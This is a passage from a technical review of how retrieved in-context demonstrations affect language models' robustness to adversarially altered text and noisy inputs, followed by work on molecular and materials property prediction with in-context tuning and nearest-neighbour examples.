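The results fit this. Without CR, average accuracy under attack was 31.8% for kNN-ICL and 31.5% for random demonstrations, compared with 35.2% to 37.0% for the three retrievers. The CR results for kNN-ICL are unusable because they contradict each other. The main results imply an accuracy of about 74% under TextBugger, while the detailed results give 29.4% for all three attacks.

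### Putting altered examples in the pool

If clean examples help only a little with altered queries, altered examples might help more. Yu and colleagues built a defence on this idea, called DARD (Demonstration Augmentation Retrieval Defences), and tested it on RTE:

1. For each test query, a retriever selects the eight most similar training examples, and duplicates are dropped.
2. The three attack programs alter each selected example, shown to the model after one demonstration, to make the model misclassify it.
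3. Only the alterations that succeed go into the pool, with their correct labels, next to the originals. This added 16,206 examples.
4. For each query, the retriever searches the enlarged pool, but a prompt may contain only one version of any source example, either the original or one of its altered forms.

Without the limit in step 4, most of the retrieved examples were variants of one another, which reduced both clean accuracy and stability. Eight copies of one example carry little more information than one, and if that example misleads the model, nothing in the prompt counteracts it.

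Adversarial training, the usual alternative, fine-tunes the model on the altered examples. This takes far more memory because it changes the model's weights instead of the pool from which examples are retrieved.

| RTE | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 71.5% | 18.5% | 74.1% |
| BM25 with DARD | 74.4% | 27.5% | 63.0% |
| SBERT | 72.2% | 8.5% | 88.2% |
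| SBERT with DARD | 74.2% | 30.7% | 58.5% |
| Instructor | 73.3% | 12.8% | 82.5% |
| Instructor with DARD | 71.4% | 20.2% | 71.7% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 30.5% | 60.5% |

DARD improved accuracy under attack with every retriever and more than tripled it with SBERT. Two baselines that need less compute, which randomly add or delete text and use BM25, reached only 17.9% and 19.7%, about the same as no defence.

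DARD with SBERT and adversarial training answered almost the same share of attacked queries correctly, 30.7% and 30.5%. Yu and colleagues conclude that DARD is better because its attack success rate is two points lower. That difference arises mainly because DARD's accuracy on clean queries is three points lower, so its accuracy drops less under attack. Matching adversarial training on attacked queries without any training is still a good result, if further tests confirm it.

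The test doesn't show whether DARD helps against an unfamiliar kind of change, because the altered examples in the pool come from the same three programs that attack the queries. Step 1 also uses the test queries to decide which examples to alter, which a deployed system can't do in advance (it could alter the whole pool instead). Yu and colleagues report inconsistent counts. They describe 872 test queries and 7,293 distinct training examples, but also say that RTE has 277 test queries and 2,489 training examples. Even the best figure, about 31%, is well below what guessing would achieve.

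Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, tested a simpler version of the remedy, without an attacker or retrieval. They altered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset in four ways: swapping neighbouring letters, replacing words with synonyms, repeating a sentence, and inserting the result of the first reasoning step. With one clean demonstration or none, synonyms lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by about 10 to 12 points, and swapped letters lowered it by 3 to 4. Some of the synonyms were odd, as in "three repasts per day".

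Zheng and Saparov then used eight demonstrations and altered some or all of them in the same way as the test problem. Altering all eight instead of none raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points for synonyms, repetition and inserted steps, with individual gains between 1.1 and 11.4 points. There was no gain for typos. They suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo was trained on so much text with typos that a few more in the prompt didn't help.

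Zhuo and colleagues had less success when they used Codex to translate questions into database queries. Adding adversarial examples to the prompt had only a limited effect on its translation of altered questions, but using more demonstrations improved stability. They used the same demonstrations for every question instead of choosing altered examples that resembled each altered question. This may be why DARD did better, but the two studies also differed in task, model and strength of attack.

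### Noisy requests to a dialogue system

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs*, come closer to a complete design because they compared retrieved demonstrations, random demonstrations and no demonstrations on the same altered inputs. Their task was slot filling, in which the model finds the important parts of a request, such as a place or a time, and labels each with its type. They tested ChatGPT on requests with typos, speech-recognition errors, paraphrases, simplified wording and wordy phrasing.

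The demonstrations were either whole requests or single phrases with their types. They came from a clean pool, a pool of automatically altered examples, or both. SBERT did the retrieving. The scores are F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when the model misses a phrase or labels one wrongly:

| Overall F1 | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Whole requests, clean pool | 65.4 | 54.4 |
| Whole requests, altered pool | 68.3 | 60.3 |
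| Whole requests, both | 62.3 | 58.2 |
| Single phrases, clean pool | 71.6 | 53.4 |
| Single phrases, altered pool | 65.6 | 61.4 |
| Single phrases, both | 63.2 | 62.8 |

Random demonstrations scored higher than retrieved ones in all six settings. ChatGPT scored 57.2 with no demonstrations and lower with demonstrations retrieved from a clean pool. Altering the pool raised scores with retrieved demonstrations by six to eight points, in line with DARD, but it helped random demonstrations only when they were whole requests.

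The typo results are another reason to report accuracy and stability separately. With whole requests from the clean pool, typos lowered F1 from 76.9 to 58.7 for random demonstrations and from 56.5 to 54.8 for retrieved ones. Retrieval lost 3% of its score and random selection lost 24%, but random selection scored higher both with and without typos. With the altered pool, retrieval lost more than random selection, 16% compared with 5%.

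Dong and colleagues attribute the poor results for retrieval to the low similarity between noisy requests and the stored examples, generally under 0.4. This can only be part of the explanation, because retrieval also did worse on clean requests in five of the six settings. The researchers entered only 30 requests of each type into ChatGPT and checked them by hand, so gaps of a few points mean nothing, but a gap that favours random selection in every setting is harder to dismiss. Retrieval did improve as they added demonstrations, while random selection stopped improving at some point, much as in the recalculated results for LLaMA-2-7B.

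### Trick questions and explanations

Other researchers measure robustness with adversarial test sets, whose questions are designed so that shortcuts give wrong answers. In one example, the model must decide whether "One of them supported her" follows from "None of them supported her". The two sentences share almost every word, so a model that relies on overlap gets it wrong. These questions aren't altered versions of the ordinary test questions, so a drop in accuracy between the ordinary and adversarial sets also reflects differences in difficulty and subject.

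*Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of choosing eight demonstrations on SNLI, an ordinary set of inference questions, and on seven adversarial sets. One method, SET-BSR, selects a group of examples that together cover the content of the query.

| Accuracy (%) | Zephyr, SNLI | Zephyr, adversarial | GPT-3.5-Turbo, SNLI | GPT-3.5-Turbo, adversarial |
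|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.1 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 61.4 |
| Embeddings (cosine) | 77.0 | 55.6 | 75.0 | 58.1 |
| BM25 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 71.4 | 56.0 |
| SET-BSR | 79.9 | 59.7 | 77.4 | 59.5 |
| Random, with explanations | 74.2 | 63.7 | 75.5 | 69.8 |

Retrieval with embeddings raised the score of Zephyr, a small open model, by ten points on SNLI but lowered it by nearly two on the adversarial sets. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained three points on SNLI and lost three on the adversarial sets. These results would be expected if the nearest examples share the query's wording but not the reasoning it needs. Choosing examples to cover the query's content worked better than choosing them by similarity alone, though for GPT-3.5-Turbo it still did worse than random selection on the adversarial sets.

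Explanations did much better. He and colleagues gave ChatGPT a few questions with human-written explanations and had it explain why each demonstration's answer was correct. The tested model then had to write its own explanation along with its answer. The content of the explanations mattered, because shuffling the explanations between examples lowered accuracy below what plain demonstrations achieved.

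The comparison isn't entirely fair to retrieval, since He and colleagues never tested retrieved examples with explanations. That would have required generating an explanation for every example in the pool, which they considered too expensive. Random examples with explanations beat retrieved examples without them, but retrieved examples with explanations might do better still.

All the models in these retrieval comparisons date from 2022 to early 2024 and are now several generations old. Stronger models may need less help with altered text. When Yu and colleagues took attacks that had worked on a smaller LLaMA-2 model and tried them on larger versions, the success rate was about six points lower for the 70-billion-weight version than for the 13-billion-weight one. However, Mixtral, which activates only some of its weights for each word, was no more stable than the smaller model from the same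 family.

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with randomly drawn demonstrations. Adding one explanation to each demonstration raised GPT-4o's average accuracy across eight adversarial test sets from 72.3% to 74.5%, a smaller gain than GPT-3.5-Turbo's eight points in the earlier study. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average stayed at about 74.3%.

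Honda and Oka therefore had GPT-4o write an explanation for every possible answer to each demonstration, including the wrong ones. The tested model also explained every possible answer to the query before choosing one. This raised the averages to 77.2% for GPT-4o and 76.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 78.9% on QQP, an ordinary set of paraphrase questions from the same source as the demonstrations.

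## Edited molecules, and models trained to use neighbours

In a 2026 perturbation study, Li and colleagues found that a single edit to a molecule could substantially worsen a language model's predictions. As a remedy, they tested in-context tuning, which fine-tunes a model on prompts that already contain similar molecules with their answers. They concluded that it "can partially expand the local trust region", meaning that predictions remained reliable over a somewhat longer distance but were still fragile.

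The in-context tuning study comes closest to testing whether similar examples stabilise predictions. In the tests on altered text, Yu and colleagues gave retrieved examples to a model whose weights stayed the same. In-context tuning also changes the weights, so any added stability could come from the training, from the neighbours in the prompt, or from both.

### Correct answers for molecules nobody has made

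The third-party site Wizwand lists three tasks among the benchmarks used by Li and colleagues. One is predicting QED, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a molecule resembles known drugs. The other two are translating a molecule into its systematic name, under the rules of the international chemistry body IUPAC, and translating such a name back into a molecule. For name-to-molecule translation, the listing has separate test sets for edit distances of one to five.

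None of these tasks needs a laboratory. A program can calculate QED for any valid structure:

$$\text{QED} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \ln d_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

Each dᵢ converts one of eight properties, such as the molecule's weight or its number of aromatic rings, into a desirability between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is the weight of that property. Other programs generate systematic names. The correct answer for an edited molecule is therefore easy to compute, whereas finding its potency would require someone to make the molecule and measure it.

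Calculated answers also limit what such a test can show. QED depends mostly on totals and counts, so one edit to a medium-sized molecule usually shifts it only a little. Activity cliffs occur in measured potency, so a model could predict QED well for edited molecules but still fail where changing one atom makes a drug inactive.

Systematic names are the opposite case, because every change to the structure changes the name. Replacing the oxygen in ethanol with nitrogen gives ethanamine (also called ethylamine), and replacing it with sulfur gives ethanethiol. The rate of changed predictions therefore can't measure stability here, so researchers have to use accuracy on the edited molecules. Grading can be too strict, because a molecule may have several acceptable names. Translating names into molecules avoids this problem, because a program can convert the model's answer to canonical SMILES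 before comparing it with the correct one.

The edited molecules may also be odd. Li and colleagues made variants with valid syntax, but chemists may never encounter some of them. For example, replacing the middle carbon of ethanol (CCO) with oxygen gives methyl hydroperoxide (COO), a reactive compound with a bond between two oxygens. A model might fail on such a molecule because its training data contained few like it, even if it handles ordinary small edits well.

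Memorisation could also explain part of the drop, because the variants start from training molecules. Interpreting the drop therefore requires knowing the model's accuracy on unedited molecules it has never seen. Suppose a model answers correctly for 90% of its training molecules and 60% of their one-edit variants. If it also gets 60% on unseen, unedited molecules, the 30-point drop is just the usual gap between remembered and new molecules. If it gets 80% on them, the variants are 20 points harder than new molecules in general, and that difference needs another explanation.

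### Reading the structure from the string

Language models may be fragile under edits because they don't reliably recover the molecular graph from a SMILES string. Wang, Feng and Wei (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested this with 2,316 questions about basic structure. They compared several models, including the chemistry model ChemLLM, with MolBasic, a version of the general model Qwen3-8B that they had trained to convert strings into graphs and back.

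| | Qwen3-8B | ChemLLM | MolBasic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct count of atoms other than hydrogen | 6.1% | 14.8% | 42.4% |
| Average error in that count | 11.9 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Correct count of bonds | 3.1% | 3.4% | 49.0% |
| Correct graph from a SMILES string | 0% | 0.04% | 94.7% |

If a model's atom count is off by 12 on average, its predictions are unlikely to track the addition of a single atom. The model may instead respond to how much the edit changes the string, which can be a lot or very little.

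The zeros in the last row probably exaggerate the problem, because the other models weren't trained to write out graphs in the required format. MolBasic wrote out almost 95% of the graphs correctly but miscounted the atoms in more than half of the molecules, so some of the difficulty must be in counting. The link to fragility under edits is plausible but still a conjecture, since none of these questions involves comparing a molecule with an edited version of itself.

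### In-context tuning step by step

An earlier paper with the same first author as the perturbation study sets out the method for molecules. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are In-Context Molecule Learners*, call their version ICMA. They used it mainly for two tasks, describing a molecule in words and producing a molecule from a description. It works as follows:

1. For each training example, find the ten most similar examples in the training set. ICMA compares molecules by vectors from a graph neural network and descriptions by BM25.
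2. Choose a few of the ten, usually two or four. Starting with the most similar, skip the j-th example with a probability of (10 − j)%.
3. Put the chosen examples in the prompt in reverse order, so that the most similar one is right before the query.
4. Adjust the model's weights to make the correct answers more probable.
5. To answer a new query, retrieve examples in the same way and give them to the tuned model.

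The skipping in step 2 is meant to add variety but adds little. When the prompt has two examples, the chance that they are the two most similar ones is 0.91 × 0.92, or about 84%.

Step 4 is the main difference from ordinary fine-tuning. If x is an input, y its correct answer and θ the weights, plain fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plain}} = \sum_{(x,y)} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

while ICMA minimises

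$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ICMA}} = \sum_{(x,y)} \Big( -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, C) \;-\!\! \sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in C}\! \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \Big)$$

where C is the set of demonstrations. The first term trains the model to answer the query with the demonstrations in view. The second trains it on the demonstrations' own answers, so a prompt with two demonstrations provides three answers to learn from instead of one.

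After ICMA, the general model Mistral-7B generated exactly the right molecule for 46.0% of descriptions, compared with 23.4% after plain fine-tuning. Gains on property prediction varied by dataset. For Galactica-125M, a small model trained on scientific text, the score rose from 0.82 to 0.89 on BACE, a set of compounds tested against an enzyme, and from 0.78 to 0.87 on BBBP, which covers passage from the blood into the brain. On three other datasets, its score rose by less than 0.01.

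### Separating the training from the neighbours

The plainly fine-tuned models had no demonstrations either in training or when answering, so those comparisons combine both ingredients. To separate them, researchers can use the same design as for altered text: keep the weights fixed, change only the demonstrations, and compare the accuracy lost to the edits. Two further comparisons, in the last rows below, address the training:

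| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Same tuned weights, nearest or random demonstrations | The similarity of the demonstrations |
| Same tuned weights, nearest or no demonstrations | Having similar demonstrations at all |
| In-context tuning or plain fine-tuning, both with nearest demonstrations | Practice in using demonstrations |
| In-context tuning or plain fine-tuning, both without demonstrations | What the weights contribute alone |

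In the third comparison, a model with ordinary fine-tuning also receives neighbours when it answers. If it does as well as the in-context-tuned model, in-context tuning was unnecessary.

ICMA's tests of different retrievers show why the distinction matters. These are results for Galactica-125M with two demonstrations, except in the first row:

| | Exactly correct molecules | Quality of descriptions (BLEU-4) |
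|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0.501 |
| In-context tuning, random examples | 29.9% | 0.533 |
| In-context tuning, best retriever | 35.5% | 0.568 |

BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. Random examples produced about 70% of the full gain on generating molecules and nearly half of the gain on descriptions. They can show the model the expected format, but a randomly chosen molecule contains little specific information about the query. Some of this gain may come from the extra answers in ICMA's training objective. The comparison also seems to change the demonstrations in both training and answering, so it doesn't show at which stage similarity helps.

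Lu, Li and Bian (2026), in *MolReJev*, made the cleaner comparison, although only on unedited molecules. They trained a model based on Qwen3-4B to choose between given labels, such as whether a compound is active against a protein. Every training prompt contained the query's four nearest labelled examples. They then kept the weights fixed and changed the demonstrations:

| | None | Four random | Four nearest |
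|---|---|---|---|
| FS-Mol, new activity tests | 0.631 | 0.640 | 0.760 |
| CYP450, drug-processing enzymes | 0.592 | 0.598 | 0.850 |
| ToxCast, toxicity | 0.559 | 0.574 | 0.632 |
| BindingDB, binding to proteins | 0.525 | 0.662 | 0.919 |
| Tox21, toxicity | 0.703 | 0.661 | 0.739 |
| Drug interactions, 86 types | 36.7% | 31.2% | 82.9% |
| Chemical reactions, 50 types | 70.1% | 77.9% | 93.0% |

The percentages are accuracies. The other figures are the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The first four rows are tasks the model had not seen in training.

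Random examples made little difference on most of these tasks, while the nearest ones clearly helped on all of them, so the benefit came mainly from similarity. Neighbours also helped a general model without molecular training, which shows that a model does not need in-context tuning to use them. However, the scores without demonstrations may be too low, because the trained model was never trained without them.

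The trained model used more than its neighbours' labels. It averaged 0.799 across 16 groups of yes-or-no tasks, compared with 0.744 for a similarity-weighted vote of the same four examples. On reactions, the model was right 91% of the time, compared with 59% for a simple majority vote.

But the model relied heavily on the nearest example. In a test on nine groups of tasks, its average score was 0.597 without examples, 0.763 with one and 0.794 with eight, so one example provided more than four-fifths of the gain from eight. This reliance could be a weakness when someone edits a molecule, because a small change can make a different example the nearest.

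One of the test cases illustrates the risk. The query was a compound tested against a protein called PLK3. The stored compound ranked as most similar had just one additional fluorine atom and was active, but the query and the other three retrieved compounds were inactive. The model correctly favoured "inactive", with a probability of about 81%. If the prompt had contained only the top-ranked compound, its label would have supported the wrong answer. (A yes-or-no label can hide a small difference in potency, so the pair isn't necessarily an activity cliff.)

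### The original molecule as a neighbour

If the pool contains the original molecule, a one-edit variant will probably retrieve it. In the earlier example, an edit that replaced four of a molecule's 50 fingerprint features left it with a Tanimoto similarity of 0.85 to the original. If each further edit replaces another four, the similarity keeps falling:

| Edits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
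| Similarity to the original | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

After one edit, few other molecules in the pool are likely to be closer to the edited molecule than the original is. After five edits, many might be, and the original may no longer appear in the prompt. So if the local trust region appears to expand, the model could be handling edits better, or the prompt could contain the answer for an almost identical molecule. The benefit also depends on the task, since copying the original's QED would often be nearly right but copying its name would always be wrong.

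The problem is worse with zero edits, because if a training molecule can retrieve itself, the model can copy the answer from the prompt. This inflates the starting accuracy and makes the drop after the first edit look larger. MolReJev prevents this by excluding each training query from its own demonstrations and keeping evaluation queries out of the pool for their task.

Whether the retrieval pool should include the original molecule depends on the intended use. A chemist modifying a compound that has already been measured has the original's value, so it belongs in the pool. Someone screening a library of unfamiliar compounds may have nothing comparable. Running the test with and without the originals would cover both situations, and the difference in results would show how much the model depends on them.

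Removing the original molecule from the pool isn't enough if the edited molecule appears elsewhere in the training data. An edit can turn one known molecule into another, as when ethanol becomes ethylamine. Such overlap was common in MolReJev's data, where 77.4% of the query molecules in the new FS-Mol tests also occurred in training records for other tests. Lu and colleagues therefore looked separately at molecules absent from training, in the 30 tests that had enough of them. For these molecules, adding four neighbours raised the score from 0.544 to 0.739, so the benefit didn't depend on the molecule having appeared in training.

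### What training on similar examples does to a model

In-context tuning needs a rule for choosing the demonstrations in training prompts, and the choice affects how the model behaves later. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrast Matters*. Their main experiment covers translation from English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German. They used four open models of one to eight billion weights and two test sets per language, one general and one specialised, which gave 32 configurations. They also tested translation of questions into database queries, on eleven databases, and a similar task in three languages.

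Malu and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with in-context tuning on random examples, on similar examples found by BM25, and on a mixture of the two. In-context tuning used zero to five demonstrations in each training prompt. The test prompts contained five, which ranged from unrelated sentences to a paraphrase of the query with the query's correct answer. They then grouped the results by whether the similarity of the closest demonstration was low (below 0.33), medium (0.33 to 0.67) or high (above 0.67).

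The broad pattern for translation was:

| Training prompts | When no demonstration is close | When one is very close |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | Better than training on similar examples | Worse than the original, untuned model |
| Random examples | Better than training on similar examples | Worse than training without demonstrations |
| Similar examples | Worst of the tuned models | Improves with similarity |
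| A mixture | Competitive | Among the best |

Models trained with random demonstrations barely improved when the prompt included a closely related one, because the demonstrations in training had rarely been useful. Training with similar demonstrations preserved the ability to use related ones but led to weaker translation when the prompt contained nothing relevant.

To find out why, Malu and colleagues followed three scores during training. The first compares a model's answers when given random examples with its answers when given none. It is high when irrelevant examples don't change the answer, which suggests that the model has learned the task in its weights. This score was lowest for models trained on similar examples. The second measures whether the model's answer resembles those in the most relevant examples, and it fell steadily when models trained on random examples.

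The third score is for blind copying. The researchers put a paraphrase of the query among the demonstrations and then shuffled the answers so that none matched its input. A model that uses relevance should follow the answer now attached to the paraphrase, even though it is wrong. The copying score is

$$\text{copy} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \neq i^*} \text{sim}(\hat{y}, y_i)\Big]$$

where i* is the position of the paraphrase, ŷ is the model's answer and yᵢ are the shuffled answers. The score is high when the output resembles an answer attached to some other, unrelated input.

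Models trained on similar examples had higher copying scores than the others, though Malu and colleagues describe the increase as mild. They call the probe a stress test, because no real prompt would have its answers shuffled this way. The score can also overstate copying, because the query's correct answer is still in the prompt, attached to an unrelated input. A model that ignores the demonstrations and translates well can therefore seem to be copying. This probably doesn't explain the higher scores, since the models trained on similar examples seemed to rely least on their weights.

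The mixture has two settings, p and ε. If p is 0.4, for example:

- 60% of training prompts contain random examples
- 20% contain the most similar examples
- 20% contain one example chosen with a preference for similarity, with random examples for the rest

In a fraction ε of the first two groups, a paraphrase of the query with its correct answer replaces one of the examples. Prompts that mix similar and random examples encourage the model to distinguish relevant examples from irrelevant ones.

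In the settings Malu and colleagues tested, the method worked about equally well with p and ε anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. Without the paraphrases, accuracy fell for queries with very close demonstrations. When p was zero, so that no similar examples were retrieved, accuracy fell in the medium range of similarity.

One exception was database queries, where training on similar examples did no harm when the demonstrations were distant. The pool was small, so even the nearest examples were often unrelated, and the training prompts already mixed similar and unrelated examples to some extent.

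### Applying this to edited molecules

ICMA and MolReJev both train almost entirely on close neighbours. If the pattern seen in translation also holds for molecules, such models should be most accurate near stored examples and less accurate as the neighbours become more distant. In-context tuning could then make predictions more reliable than plain fine-tuning does after one or two edits, but less reliable after five. An average over all edit distances would hide this difference, so researchers should report accuracy at each distance for both methods.

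MolReJev's results only partly fit this prediction. On drug interactions, random examples lowered accuracy from 36.7% to 31.2%, and on BindingDB the four least similar examples lowered the score from 0.525 to 0.437, which is worse than guessing. But on reactions, even the least similar examples raised accuracy slightly, from 70.1% with no examples to 73.5%. Malu and colleagues' findings may not fully carry over to chemistry tasks, because they didn't test classification and the labels for these tasks differ from translations.

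Copying would be easy to detect in the naming tasks. Researchers could count how often the model's answer exactly matches the name of a demonstration, which is always an error if the pool excludes the query. A measure based on shared text, such as BLEU, would be less suitable because it would give a copied name a high score when only one part of the name should have changed.

Adapting the training mixture to molecules would mean replacing the paraphrases. The closest equivalent is another SMILES spelling of the same molecule, such as OCC for CCO, with the same answer. This might make the model less sensitive to spelling, but it would also reward copying from any demonstration that looks nearly identical. Adding one-edit variants with recalculated answers could counteract that by showing the model when a near neighbour's answer has to be changed. Software can generate as many of these pairs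 as needed for QED and systematic names, but for potency, researchers would have to rely on existing measurements of similar compounds, including the known activity cliffs.

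## Inputs far from every stored example

A nearest-neighbour search always returns k examples, even if nothing in the pool resembles the query. The prompt then has the usual format, but its examples may carry little information about the answer. This can be worse for a model that has undergone in-context tuning. Malu and colleagues found that training on similar examples weakened translation when the prompt contained nothing relevant.

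Retrieval could extend the reliable range to new regions, or it could only improve predictions where the pool is dense. An average over a test set can't show which. Here are invented errors for a solubility task, in logarithmic units, sorted by the distance from the query to its nearest stored example:

| | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.4 | Distance 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
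| Retriever A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Retriever B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Both retrievers lower the average error by the same amount. But if the error must be at most 0.8, retriever A meets this requirement only up to a distance of 0.2, the same as without demonstrations, while retriever B meets it up to 0.4.

### The applicability domain

Chemists call the region in which they trust a model its applicability domain. They usually define it by distance to the training data. Variational AI's *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*, a company blog post, gives Tanimoto distance between Morgan fingerprints as the common choice. With a cut-off c, the domain contains every molecule x for which

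$$D(x) = \min_i \big(1 - \text{sim}(x, x_i)\big) \le c$$

where the xᵢ are the training molecules. If the smoothness condition holds, the error of an answer copied from the nearest example is at most L·D(x), so the guarantee weakens steadily with distance.

The best-known evidence that distance predicts error comes from the drug company Merck. In *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004) looked for a way to predict how accurate a QSAR model would be on a new molecule. They repeatedly trained models on part of the data and predicted the rest, using 20 of Merck's own sets of activity measurements. Two of the measures they tried seemed useful, a molecule's similarity to the nearest training molecule and the number of neighbours it had in the training set.

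The applicability domain differs from the reliable range, which counts edits from a particular input. An edit can move a molecule away from the original but leave it inside the domain. In the earlier example, replacing ethanol's oxygen with nitrogen changed the nearest neighbour from 1-propanol to propylamine, but the nearest neighbour's similarity stayed at 0.63.

The pool is also only part of the relevant data for a language model, because its training data included text about chemistry. Busch and colleagues asked nine models to predict antiviral potencies released in 2025, after the models' training data ended. With no examples in the prompt, the correlations between predicted and measured potencies ranged from 0.03 to 0.70, with a median of 0.37. The models ranked the molecules partly correctly but got the scale so wrong that predicting the average potency for every molecule would have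 given smaller squared errors. Even distant examples might help correct the scale, since they show which values are typical.

Variational AI argues in a post that powerful machine learning should make accurate predictions outside a cautious applicability domain. It bases this argument on how broadly machine learning generalises in other fields, and leaves the evidence for molecules to a later post.

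### Steel strength from near and far examples

Wang and colleagues varied how far the demonstrations were from the input. They used 312 steels with known compositions and yield strengths. Yield strength is the stress at which a metal begins to deform permanently, measured in megapascals (MPa). Six language models predicted a steel's yield strength from its composition, given 5 to 25 other steels as demonstrations. To choose the demonstrations, the researchers converted each composition into coordinates and took the nearest steels, the farthest or a random selection. For comparison, they trained a random forest on the same examples.

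| Demonstrations | Error of the language models as examples increase | Compared with the random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest | High, with no clear trend | Most did worse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly better |
| Random | Falls | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did better as examples increased |
| Nearest | Falls | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did better throughout |

With 25 nearest neighbours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average error of 80.5 MPa. The best specialised method on this data set, TPOT-Mat, has an error of 79.9 MPa, but the two figures come from different test procedures. TPOT-Mat trains on 80% of the data, or about 250 steels, while each Claude prompt contained only 25. Wang and colleagues consider this promising for fields with little data, but the retriever picked those 25 from all the other steels, so the method still depends on a large pool. Results with randomly chosen examples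 better show how well a model can predict from only 25 measurements.

A plain nearest-neighbour predictor became less accurate as it included more distant steels, while the language models improved. The models were therefore not just taking a simple average. However, an average that gives much more weight to the closest steels might also improve, so the result doesn't rule out the kernel account.

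Prompting with the farthest examples is an artificial test of distance, because most of the steels presumably had similar steels in the data set that the researchers left out of the prompt. A truly unusual steel would also resemble less of the model's training data, so predictions for it could be even worse.

The experiment shows that accuracy depends on proximity, but it doesn't measure stability under perturbation, because Wang and colleagues changed the demonstrations but not the query's composition. They perturbed inputs only in other tasks, without demonstrations. These were the science questions and a task in which LLM-Prop, a smaller fine-tuned language model, predicts an electronic property called the band gap from a written description of a crystal. Reordering the description's sentences raised LLM-Prop's average error by 12.9%, and adding one sentence from another material's description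 raised it by 39%. Testing stability on the steels would require changing a composition slightly, retrieving examples again and comparing the two predictions with the two true strengths.

### Repeated outputs

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompt contained the 25 steels farthest from the one it was asked about, it kept predicting the same few strengths for very different compositions. It did this less with random examples and least with the nearest ones. Wang and colleagues call this behaviour "mode collapse" and suggest that the model defaults to a safe range of values, possibly from its training data.

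A simpler explanation may be that many of the prompts were almost identical except for the query, because the steels farthest from most compositions are probably the same few outliers. Under the kernel account, examples at about the same distance from the query also get about equal weights, so their average is nearly the same each time.

When the prompt contains the stored examples nearest to each query, the demonstrations change from query to query, so the outputs would vary even if the model only copied the closest answer. Varied outputs are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how composition affects strength.

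### Molecules with a new core

To make test molecules differ from the stored examples, researchers often split the data by scaffold, the core ring structure that remains after removing the side chains. Molecules with the same scaffold go into the same part of the data, so no test molecule shares a scaffold with any molecule in the pool. This is harder than a random split but doesn't guarantee a large distance. For example, toluene and 3-methylpyridine have different scaffolds but differ in only one ring atom.

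Chan, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *MOLE-RAG*, used such a split to test six language models on nine properties. Their system, MolE-RAG, adds three things to the prompt:

- five passages from the chemistry literature
- a description of the query molecule, with its names, functional groups and calculated descriptors such as weight
- the five most similar molecules from the training set, with their answers

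They also tested some of these additions separately on the six yes-or-no tasks. The scores below are averages over the six models. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The last row is calculated from the individual models' results.

| Added to the prompt | BBBP | BACE | HIV | Tox21 | ClinTox | SIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.8 | 53.6 | 52.8 | 52.1 | 50.5 | 50.6 |
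| Literature passages | 57.9 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| Five random molecules | 59.7 | 55.8 | – | 51.3 | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| Five nearest molecules | 73.3 | 73.3 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 59.6 | 53.6 |
| All three additions | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 61.4 | 58.8 | 53.0 |

The nearest molecules account for almost all of the benefit. They raised the average score by about 13 points, while the literature passages raised it by little more than one. Random molecules added less than two points on the five tasks that have results for them. So similarity is still informative when the molecules have different cores.

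The full system scored lower than using the nearest molecules alone on all six tasks, by 2.6 points on average. The extra text and descriptors may have made the models rely less on the more useful examples. For the three numerical properties, the full system reduced every model's error, but Chan and colleagues don't separate the effects of the additions in the same way. Mistral-7B's error on the FreeSolv energies fell by 67%, but its original predictions were so far off that almost any guidance on scale would have helped.

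Several cases showed little or no gain. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, went from 48.2 to 48.3 on BBBP, the blood–brain task, and stayed near chance on most of the other tasks. ChemDFM, a model trained on chemistry, already scored 79.0 on BBBP and fell to 78.1 with the full system. On SIDER, a set of drug side effects, the best model reached only 56.6. On ClinTox, which covers toxicity in clinical trials, the best language model scored 63.3, while a neural network built for molecular graphs has scored 90.4. A small model may be unable to use the examples, and they may add little when a model has already learned the relevant chemistry. The ClinTox gap, however, suggests that a molecule's structure contains information that its five neighbours don't convey.

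The results are encouraging for new scaffolds, but they are averages over whole test sets. Sorting the test molecules by similarity to their nearest neighbour would show whether predictions improved for the most distant ones or mainly for molecules like 3-methylpyridine.

### Language models against a vote of the neighbours

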